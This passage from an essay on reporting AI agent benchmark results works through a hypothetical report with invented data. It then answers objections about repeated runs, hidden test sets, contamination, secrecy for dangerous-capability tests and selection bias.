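Suppose the developer had made three attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. With invented data, its full report could read:

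> We estimate the probability that one attempt succeeds, averaged over long software jobs like those our customers send us. A script drew ten jobs at random from the 640 that customers submitted in June with automatic tests. An attempt succeeds if all the job's tests pass. We tested version 4.1 of the agent in its standard harness, with default settings and no internet access, and had not run the agent on any of these jobs before. It made three attempts at each job, as we had fixed in advance. Every attempt began from a clean copy of the software, with no memory of earlier attempts or feedback from them. The agent succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, or 73%. The successes per job were 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, so it solved nine jobs at least once and five every time. The 95% credible interval for the average success rate on jobs of this kind is about 47% to 87%. It comes from a hierarchical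 model with jobs as the independent units, a uniform prior on the average success rate and a Gamma(1, 1) prior on how similar the jobs are. Each attempt could use up to 5 million tokens and eight hours. Successful attempts used 2.1 million tokens, three hours and $14 on average, and failed ones used 4.6 million tokens, seven hours and $31. One attempt stopped before the agent's first action because a server was down. We repeated it, under a rule we had set beforehand, and left out nothing else.

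The report still includes the nine solved jobs, but its headline success rate is now 73% instead of 90%. A customer can also work out that the developer spent $556 in total, or about $25 per success, although a successful attempt cost $14.

A journalist or buyer who can't get these facts could write:

> The developer says its agent solved 9 of 10 long software tasks, but has not said how it chose the tasks or how many attempts the agent made at each. The result therefore does not show how often the agent would succeed on its first try.

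With more space, the writer could add that if the agent had up to three attempts per task, its single-attempt success rate could be as low as 24%, even assuming the ten tasks were a random sample.

### Objections

A full report takes little extra work because it describes runs that have already happened; doing more runs is the expensive part. One attempt at each of ten tasks is acceptable if the report gives the resulting wide interval. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement because a single run can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Repeated runs make sense for a buyer who needs consistency, but a tester who mainly wants to know the success rate on new jobs should usually spend money on more tasks first.

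Running only part of a suite also saves money, but *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial run can cover the wrong groups of tasks. A tester who does this should pick tasks at random within each group and publish a list of the groups with the number of tasks run in each.

Test content can leak into the training data of later models, which then score well on tasks they have effectively seen. Because of this risk, ISED proposes that evaluators hold back part of their test sets, possibly a large part. Evaluators can still publish success counts under stable code names, since a row like "Task 7: 2 of 3" reveals almost nothing about the task but lets readers compare agents task by task. The *ETA* format also includes a content hash for each piece of evidence, which is a short code calculated from the file. If the developer later shows the file to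 an auditor, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it.

If developers repeatedly submit agents to the same hidden test, even results published under task code names can leak information, because developers learn which changes help on which tasks. In that case, the tester can instead publish just the number of tasks with zero, one, two or three successes. These counts are enough to calculate the interval and pass@k, but not to make a paired comparison.

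Evaluators have stronger reasons to keep details of dangerous-capability tests secret, because a transcript of a successful cyberattack also shows readers how to carry it out. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. ISED recommends describing how the evaluators built and checked a secret test set, perhaps with synthetic examples in place of real questions.

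A developer can publish the number of attempts under either approach. Knowing whether Irregular tried each challenge five times or thirty would probably not help an attacker, and readers need that number to interpret both the 20 successes and the two failures. The case for publishing costs is less clear, because attackers might use a low cost per success to decide where to look. A developer could give the outside body the exact cost and publish a broad range.

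The strongest objection to reporting an interval is that it can make a poor sample look scientific. If the developer had picked its ten jobs by hand because they suited the agent, the same 22 successes in 30 attempts would still produce an interval of 47% to 87%, and the calculation would not reveal the problem. ISED describes a confidence interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions, which holds only to the extent that those questions resemble the ones tested.

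Leaving out the interval would make this worse, because readers would take 73% as exact. It is better to print the selection rule in the same sentence as the interval, so that nobody can quote one without the other. The developer can also run the agent on a few jobs from another source, or report the score of an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, a customer-service test, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks, a kind of flaw that a do-nothing agent exposes. If the developer can't explain why its ten jobs resemble anyone else's, it should make no claims about other jobs.
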